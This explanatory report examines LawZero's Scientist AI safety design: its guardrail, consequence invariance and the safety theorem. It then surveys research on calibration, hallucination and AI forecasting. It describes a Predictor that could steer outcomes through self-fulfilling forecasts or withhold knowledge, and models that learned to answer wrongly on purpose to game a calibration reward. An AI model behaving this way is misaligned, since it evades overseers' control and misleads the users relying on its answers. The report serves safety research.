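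| New evidence | Chance of it if the river is clean | Chance of it if the river is polluted | Probability that the river is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 50% |
| The council writes that the river is clean | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| A swimming club writes the same | 90% | 20% | 88% |
| A laboratory measures high levels of bacteria | 4% | 80% | 26% |

The council's statement is weak evidence, because a council that wants tourists might well say the same thing about a polluted river. The laboratory result outweighs both statements.

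This requirement is also meant to address a shortage of training examples. Outside science and mathematics, few records state plain facts, so the Predictor would otherwise get little practice at answering factual questions about subjects such as politics. Developers ask it during training whether each claim is true, which gives it practice on every subject people write about.

Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become central to the Predictor's explanations because one fact can explain a lot of data. River pollution, for example, would explain the laboratory result, dead fish and an outbreak of stomach illness, while an account based only on what people like to say would need a separate explanation for each. They support this assumption with informal arguments, and it seems weakest where nothing contradicts what people say. If nobody had tested the river or fallen ill, "the river is clean"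 and "people here say the river is clean" would explain the same records.

### The Predictor, the Explainer and the deployment layer

The Predictor takes a statement *y* and some context *x*, and gives a probability Q(*y* | *x*). Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(*y* | *x*) = P_0(*y* | *x*, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is the fixed set of *n* training records. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because only the prior and the evidence determine it, whatever effects the answer might have. It can still be wrong if the evidence is poor.

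The Explainer is a second trained model, which suggests latent statements that might help answer a question. If someone asks whether any swimmers will fall ill on Saturday, the Explainer might suggest "sewage overflowed into the river on Thursday". The Predictor then estimates the probability of an overflow and the probability of illness with and without one. If these are 30%, 50% and 5%, the answer is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%. For harder questions, the system averages over several sets of suggestions. It can also show the suggestions to the user as an explanation.

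Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer, which they call the generator, needn't meet the same safety standard as the Predictor. They compare the two to an untrusted person who proposes a proof and a trusted one who checks it. The Predictor can give a low probability to a misleading suggestion. But checking the suggestions doesn't reveal what the Explainer left out. For example, every statement in an explanation could be true even if the explanation never mentions sewage.

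The deployment layer is ordinary program code that decides whether to release an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%. The code then has the Predictor estimate how likely serious harm is if the user sees that number, and how likely the same harm is if the user gets no answer. The estimate for releasing the number is 30%, so the code withholds the 55% figure and returns "noprediction".

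The paper measures the increase in risk in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds from −4.6 to −0.8, an increase of about 3.7. The code withholds any answer that raises the log-odds by a limit α or more. This scale makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters, because raising a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about as much as raising it from 1% to 9%.

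The system can still be used to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues show that anyone could in principle recover an ordinary language model's predictions by asking the Predictor which word comes next in a document. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore suggest that public users should get answers only to factual questions, not to questions about what an agent would do. For instance, the system would refuse to say how an expert chemist in the user's position would make LSD.

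### Consequence invariance

To show why rewarding accurate forecasts can be dangerous, LawZero describes a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the World Cup. The player can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the prediction come true. Training that rewarded a Predictor for the accuracy of its released forecasts could similarly teach it to make them come true.

Consequence invariance requires that training never favour a Predictor for what its answers cause in the world. Developers must therefore finalise the data before training starts and never reward the network for events that follow its answers. They also can't choose between saved versions of the network based on which one forecast best after release, though a company would normally want to. They may record what happened after a release, but may use those records only as ordinary data for training a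 later Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. They imagine shuffling the possible futures, so that each one changes places with another that the prior considers equally likely, while the past stays the same. If σ is such a shuffle, a Predictor is consequence-invariant when

Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every shuffle and every pair of questions that it can be asked. A fair referee is similar, and would make the same calls if the two teams swapped shirts.

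The Bayesian posterior passes this test because a shuffle doesn't change the prior or the past data, so Bayes' rule gives the same number before and after. A Predictor that answers 50% to everything can pass too, so passing doesn't show that a Predictor is any good. A partly trained network will almost certainly fail, because its mistakes won't be symmetrical. The paper therefore applies the requirement to the training process, which must treat a network and its shuffled version alike.

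### A random walk that a forecast can steer

In the paper's main example, a marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the Predictor states the probability of a step to the right. If the forecast is from 25% to 75%, the marker moves right with exactly that probability, so any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling.

A Predictor could use this to steer the marker to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. All of its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

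Here one shuffle swaps left and right. An invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | *z*) = 1 − Q(right | −*z*),

where *z* is the marker's position. Its forecasts at +3 and −3 must therefore add up to 100%, and its forecast at zero must be 50%.

| What the Predictor does | Forecast at −3 | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at +3 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't steer | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
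| Steers towards +5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steers towards 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

Steering towards zero passes because zero is its own mirror image. This is a serious gap even in this simple example. After 100 steps, the marker has about a 24% chance of being within two steps of zero without steering, and about a 96% chance with steering towards zero.

Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add a variation that closes it. They put the marker on a circle and move it by a random amount at the start. Every rotation of the circle is then a valid shuffle, so an invariant Predictor can't favour any position. The protection therefore depends on how much symmetry the situation has.

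This makes it hard to say what the definition rules out in the real world. A future in which people lose control of an AI is not the mirror image of one in which they keep it. The mathematics allows the underlying random events to be shuffled, but a shuffle might turn "the operators lose control" into a jumble of unrelated outcomes that no question of reasonable length could describe. The definition covers only questions the Predictor can be asked, so such a shuffle would place no limit on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this caveat critical but don't analyse it. They also accept that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

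### Forecasting the effects of its own answers

The guardrail works only if the Predictor can forecast what its answers will cause. The paper addresses this requirement by treating the release of an answer as an intervention, meaning a change that someone makes to the world from outside.

Suppose the question is again whether swimmers will fall ill on Saturday. Someone who learns that a careful forecaster has published 90% should conclude that the river is probably polluted. But if a program simply sets the published number to 90%, the river is no dirtier than before, and only the swimmers' behaviour changes. Statisticians write this as do(Q̃ = 90%), where Q̃ is the released answer. The Predictor has to learn that such an intervention can affect the future but is not evidence about the past.

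The deployment code can then look for a forecast that stays correct after people read it:

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(Q̃ = *q*)).

If the chance of illness after publishing *q* is 0.6 − 0.5*q*, the only solution is 40%. Publishing 90% would frighten more people away and cut the chance of illness to 15%, but the forecast would be false. When there are several solutions, as with self-fulfilling forecasts of a bank run, the code chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. If there is no solution, it can choose the number that comes closest. The system as a whole therefore sometimes chooses between outcomes, but the Predictor isn't supposed to.

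Training the Predictor to answer these what-if questions well is harder, and Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem. Ordinary data contain few cases in which someone published an arbitrary forecast just to see what happened. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations where forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data.

### The safety bound

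The theorem concerns a harmful event H that the developers choose, such as the system making it harder for people to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with a system that never answers.

Training starts from a random network and gradually reduces its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands, each containing Predictors with about the same loss. They then define two quantities:

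- R_shell is the highest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Before training, the dangerous share of a band is at most R_shell. After training, it is at most C_bad × R_shell, by the definition of C_bad. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is an average of these post-training shares, weighted by how likely the trained network is to land in each band. An average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the overall probability is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

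If one in a billion Predictors in the worst band were dangerous and training could multiply this share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the upper limit would be 100%, which is uninformative.

The theorem therefore follows by simple algebra from the assumption that training can't greatly increase the dangerous share. Whether the result is reassuring depends on two numbers that, as the paper acknowledges, nobody can calculate directly in practice. LawZero announced that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions, which include the assumption that these two numbers are small.

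Consequence invariance is a reason to expect C_bad to be small. Training might still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, for example because they are easier to reach from a random starting point, but it would not reward them for being dangerous. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning.

R_shell is harder to reason about. The theorem depends on what share of the random networks that predict as well as a trained one would be dangerous. But a typical random network gives meaningless answers, and nobody will ever draw one by chance that predicts that well.

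Readers who don't accept the assumption about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior, so the whole system would be as safe as a guardrail that used the posterior. But the paper also has to assume that this ideal guardrail is safe over its whole period of use, including the combined effect of many answers that each seemed acceptable.

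### The rarity argument

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why dangerous Predictors should be rare. Suppose the chatbot can slowly make 100 healthy users seriously ill only if the guardrail approves 100 harmful messages to each of them. The Predictor must then make 10,000 separate errors, all in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

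The argument depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. Suppose 1% of Predictors make the same error, predicting that a gradual series of friendly messages can't harm people. Each of these Predictors would approve all 10,000 messages because of that one error.

| Cause of the errors | Share of Predictors that make one particular error | Share that make all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every error is independent | 1% | 10^−20,000 |
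| One shared flaw causes every error | 1% | 1% |
| A shared flaw causes one in 1,000 errors, and the rest are independent | About 1% | 0.001% |

Even a shared flaw that causes very few of the individual errors completely changes the result. We should expect shared flaws in a neural network because it uses the same parameters to answer many different questions.

Bengio and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence, because R_shell is defined as the true share of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, whatever causes them. They are right, and the objection doesn't refute the theorem. But if the true share is 1%, the theorem can't bring the limit below 1% unless training makes dangerous Predictors rarer. The reason to think R_shell is small was the tiny number, which depends on independence.

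They also argue that a Predictor with errors across many answers would have a higher loss and so fall into a different band. This helps if the training questions cover the flaw well. Suppose the posterior puts the risk of a message at 5% and the flawed Predictor puts it at 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, this error adds an average of 0.15 to the loss on each such question. If only one training question in 10,000 is like this, the average loss rises by just 0.000015. The paper requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, but doesn't say how large. A higher loss also doesn't make a Predictor safe, because the theorem needs dangerous Predictors to be rare in every band.

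A more detailed, geometric version of the argument treats each question as a separate direction in which the Predictor's answers can be off. Suppose there are a million directions and 10,000 of them matter for the harm. If the Predictor's error points in a random direction, on average about 1% of its squared size will lie along those 10,000. With so many dimensions, a random error almost never concentrates on a small group of questions, and the paper's formula gives a probability below 10^−849 that at least 2% lies along the harmful directions.

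But a trained network's errors don't point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues accept that harmful errors can stop being rare if they line up with changes that barely affect the loss and that many networks share. A mistaken belief about friendly messages could be such a change. They therefore state the rarity as an assumption and add a separate term for how far real starting networks differ from the random ideal.

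In a 2025 talk, Bengio gave an earlier version of the argument using the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, a random player wins with a probability of 10^−200. Go programs routinely win, though, because a single skill produces all 100 moves. They get this skill from training that guides them towards good moves, and consequence-invariant training would not guide a Predictor towards harm in this way. So Go supports the claim that the guidance has to come from training, but it also shows that multiplying the odds of each move is a poor way to predict what a trained network will do. The safety case therefore depends much more on C_bad than the figure of 10^−20,000 suggests.

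### A partial answer to the latent-knowledge problem

An honest Predictor also has to give answers that reflect what it has learned. In the example of the stolen diamond, a model could instead learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe. Scientist AI lets people ask separately whether the diamond is in the vault and whether an observer would say that it is, a distinction that an ordinary language model isn't trained to make.

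This works only if the Predictor interprets the factual question as people intend it. It might take "the river is clean" to mean "informed people say the river is clean". Bengio and colleagues argue that the data will usually expose such a misreading, because a statement's meaning has to fit its translations, the statements that contradict it and any relevant measurements. For example, what people say about the river can't explain bacteria in a water sample. But if nobody ever discovers a theft, no later evidence would distinguish "a theft happened" from "informed people say a theft happened". The Predictor would have to apply the right meaning learned from cases where people did find out.

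When asked after his talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this problem. He said he had arguments that the meanings of latent statements shouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule out drift. He suggested testing whether the Predictor interprets these statements the way an ordinary language model does. That test would detect a large drift, though a language model also learned its meanings from human writing.

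The design guarantees that people can trust the Predictor when it is confident, but not that it will reveal everything it knows. The paper calls this epistemic caution. At a level of 10%, for example, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. With enough training, the share of questions on which it fails is supposed to shrink towards zero.

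The proof of this is also short, because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask. Answers close to the posterior can't be much more confident than the posterior. The result still allows rare exceptions, and one might occur just when a guardrail is evaluating an unusual proposal from an agent.

The risk of future harm is rarely close to 0% or 100%, so Bengio poses questions about the probability itself. Whether swimmers will fall ill is uncertain, but the statement "given the data, the probability of illness is between 15% and 20%" is either true or false. A guardrail could block an action unless the Predictor is confident that the probability of harm is below a set limit. Under this rule, a Predictor that withheld knowledge would cause false alarms more often than disasters.

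The Explainer is meant to make it harder for a Predictor's reasons to stay hidden. Its statements feed into the answer, and training penalises probabilities that don't fit together. If a Predictor gave a river a low risk for a hidden reason, it would have to either state that reason or give probabilities that conflict with one another. But the Predictor can also answer directly without the Explainer, and its internal calculations may contain information that it can't put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem, but argue that a hidden process would still have to cause many coordinated errors to do serious harm, and that Predictors with such errors are rare. Their answer to the latent-knowledge problem therefore relies on the rarity argument.

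### What the argument leaves out

The theorem defines danger relative to the Bayesian posterior, which may be wrong. If nothing in the training data suggested that long conversations with a chatbot could harm anyone, the posterior would give that harm a low probability. The guardrail would approve the messages and users might get hurt, but the Predictor would not count as dangerous under the paper's definition. Bengio and colleagues list honest mistakes of this kind as outside the scope of their argument.

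They also exclude deliberate misuse, training data chosen to steer the Predictor, and agents built on top of it. The theorem covers a single Predictor, and they leave open what happens when several interact. This could matter if many companies used copies of the same Predictor to check one another's agents, because any flaw would be in every copy.

Some of the assumptions are testable. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the Predictor pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or what someone said. If it assigns the same probability to statements like "the river is clean" and "the council says the river is clean", whatever the subject, it has probably failed to learn the distinction. Developers could also check whether its answers stay the same when they reword or translate a question.

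To test the theorem's assumptions, researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. They could also check whether information available to the training process, such as the size of its adjustments, predicts which networks have harmful flaws. If it does, C_bad could be large.

Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would only weakly support it. Even 300 independent training runs without a dangerous Predictor would establish, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1% of runs produce one. That also assumes the researchers would recognise a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can't certify safety without either an argument about the structure of the networks or a way to sample them fairly at each level of loss.

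### Responses since July

The paper has received more news coverage than independent technical review. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented the paper the next day as support for an AI that watches, judges and blocks the models companies already run. That claim goes further than the theorem, which limits only the danger from the Predictor's own released answers.

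An earlier critique, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, repeats the objection to tool AI that the best answer to a question such as how to cure cancer might include building an agent. The 2026 design partly addresses this, because its guardrail would estimate the harm from releasing that answer. But to make that estimate, the Predictor would have to foresee what people would build and what the resulting agent would do, which may be much harder than answering the original question.

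In September, Lu and Bengio described the Predictor as one of several safety components. They would combine it with limits on what agents can access, independent checks and human review, so that one failure doesn't disable every protection. This would help if all of the Predictor's answers shared a flaw, as long as the other checks don't rely on the Predictor.

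## Calibrated confidence in language models

The safety argument for Scientist AI assumes that training can bring a neural network's probabilities close to the right ones. Most of the evidence on how close real networks get comes from ordinary language models. Researchers ask a model questions, record its confidence, and check how often it is right.

### Three ways to get a confidence level

Suppose someone asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and it correctly answers 1932. Researchers could find out how confident it was from its token probabilities, in this case the probability it gave to "1932". Reading this number takes almost no extra computation, but many companies don't let users see it. The model may also give some of its probability to other wordings, such as "in March 1932". If it reasons in writing first, it has usually settled on a year before it answers, so the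 probability of "1932" may be close to 100% even if the reasoning was shaky.

Another way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. This works with any model and takes only one query. But the stated number is text that the model generates, and it may depend on how the prompt was worded or on how people usually talk about confidence.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence, which takes more computation, is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. If the model says 1932 seven times out of ten, 1930 twice and 1923 once, its confidence in 1932 is 70%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a refinement called semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning so that "1932" and "in March 1932" count as the same answer. If a model makes the same mistake every time, this method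 assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. This worked fairly well across many tasks, and better when the prompt also included several of the model's other answers to the same question. On multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, larger models were well calibrated when the questions were in the right format.

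They also trained models to estimate whether they would know an answer before proposing one. The estimates rose, as they should, when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint. But they were poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks, a weakness that later methods share.

### How training changes calibration

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect good calibration after pretraining. Suppose a model assigns 80% of its total probability to the texts it rates as likely, but those texts make up only 70% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down and those of all other texts up would reduce the model's loss. A network flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should therefore have learned it during training.

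Further training can make a model less calibrated. A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, compares the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options with how often those options were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and clearly less well afterwards.

A reward for correct answers could easily have this effect. Suppose a model justifiably gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B a 40% chance. Picking A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would make it right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while always picking A would make it right in 60%. Training therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

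According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when researchers inferred it from their token probabilities.

### How well current models know what they know

In one of the hardest recent tests, a model had to predict which research problems it could solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study shapes. The model had to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give each one a probability. It then worked on them for almost three weeks, with web search, computer algebra and parallel copies of itself.

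The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or had flawed wording. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, and Lean proofs support all nine, though some assume a few geometric facts.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 |
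| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 |

Weighting each gap by its number of problems gives the expected calibration error:

(42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87 ≈ 51.3 points.

The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score for answering 50% on every problem (0.25) or 10% on every problem (0.093).

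The probabilities still helped to rank the problems. The model solved four of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing power could use the ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate the chance of solving them.

The model may have been overconfident partly because it had to find 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of success and rounded its estimates up to fill the list. But this wouldn't explain why it was also far too confident about the problems it rated at 70% or 80%. It was much better at recognising failure after trying than at predicting it. Separate copies of the model checked each result, and it didn't claim a solution to any of the 75 problems that remained open.

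Models do much better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence gives an average Brier score of 0.1875.

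| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guesser who says 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Newer models weren't always better, since Flash-Lite was one of Google's most recent models in the test. Flash-Lite's confidence was usually either about 25% or more than 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence range and was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question.

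These scores also depend on accuracy, because a model that is right and certain every time gets a perfect score of zero. The human comparison is weak too, because it involves one person with internet access and a minute per question. But the best models can state useful confidence levels on questions of this kind.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with three to nine billion parameters, state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. The paper also describes a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that a model's activations contain separate signals for how likely an answer is to be right and how much confidence the model will state. The activations may therefore contain information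 about the model's reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

### Why tests teach guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucinations. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday can give every date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, but any date it picks will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They build on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once indicates how much remains unseen.

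A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for that answer and the tenth gave only partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this scoring to a multiple-choice exam in which a wild guess may be right but a blank answer always scores zero.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, but an average of 70 if it guesses, with an average of 30 wrong answers. A developer who compares two versions of the model by score will therefore usually pick the one that guesses.

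Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above some target *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Target 50% (lose 1) | Target 75% (lose 3) | Target 90% (lose 9) |
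|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a target of 75%, the model that guesses loses two points on each of the 40 questions and scores −20, while the model that doesn't guess still scores 60. Researchers can also vary the target and check whether a model stops answering when its chance of being correct falls below it, even if the model never states its confidence as a number.

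Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, since developers mostly compete on the main ones. They published a version of the argument in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument proves that current grading favours guessing, but not how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from that grading. Experiments that change the reward give some indication.

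### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence *q*. Their reward is

1 − (*q* − 1)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong.

This is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

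*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

The researchers tested this by training a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen on a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from many questions, so the model often had to answer without the information it needed. They then tested the model on six other datasets.

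| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

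The ordinary reward seems to have trained the model to report nearly 100% confidence in every answer. It was right 63% of the time and its calibration error was 37 points, the same error it would have had if it always reported 100%. Its calibration on HotpotQA improved only because it got more answers right. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. Telling the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty helped much less, reducing its error from 37 to 34 points. But the 21-point error on unfamiliar data is still large. On some of those datasets, the model also gave contradictory answers on different attempts, with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

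Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that if the Brier score is the entire reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Small models trained this way ended up giving almost no correct answers.

Giving the Brier score twice as much weight as correctness rewards deliberately wrong answers whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. For example, a model with a 40% chance of being right gets 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average if it answers honestly, but zero if it deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence.

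Tan and colleagues saw this on their version of HotpotQA, where the doubled penalty cut a model's accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Sometimes a model trained with a faulty reward wrote "Unknown" and gave a confidence of zero. A user would take this to mean that the model couldn't answer, even though it might have had a reasonable chance of finding the answer.

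They worked out the general conditions under which a reward doesn't encourage deliberate failure, and the formula used by Damani and colleagues meets them. They also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the models' confidence mostly shifted in the intended direction. A guardrail's developers, for example, might accept some underconfidence about whether an action is safe. But one of the more cautious rewards reduced accuracy on the easier problems in a mathematics dataset from 53% to 33%, although in theory it didn't encourage wrong answers.

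Both sets of experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. They also scored answers against fixed datasets, so self-fulfilling forecasts weren't a concern.

### Forecasting real events

Questions about the future are the closest existing test of what people would want from an oracle. A model can't have seen the answers in its training data, and anyone can eventually check them. Some earlier claims about AI forecasting came from tests on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that in such tests, a search engine that misdates pages can reveal the outcome.

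Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this with live tournaments. In early 2026, 173 AI bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions. A negative score means that the bots did worse.

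| Tournament | Score of the bot team against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the summer figures. The difference was far too small to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots didn't help.

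These bots are systems built around language models. The spring winner searched for news in several ways at once and combined several forecasts. Metaculus's own bots, which used a simpler method, received a news summary and a prompt with instructions to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the event might or might not occur, and then to give a probability.

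Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* predicted that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

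The human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports the objection that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. In spring 2026, it reported Brier scores on market questions of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. Cassi's system has since closed that gap.

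A more serious problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market's probability for these questions. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying that probability, and none clearly did better. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a system can forecast better than the market.

The live tournaments are better evidence, and they have changed some people's minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, concluded in August that language models were close to competing with the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they couldn't. AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition at the time. On ordinary forecasting questions, AI now roughly matches skilled people.

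### Questions unlike the ones in the tests

People will often want to ask an oracle what would happen if they did something. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best people. Answering conditional questions well matters a great deal for Scientist AI, because its guardrail has to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

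Forecasts of AI progress have been poor too. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI then solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. A system with an excellent record on elections and car sales could therefore still underestimate what the next AI model can do.

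Forecasts many years ahead are harder to assess, because the system that made them would be obsolete by the time anyone could check them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether good calibration on well-specified questions extends to vaguer ones about the distant future.

### Errors that an average hides

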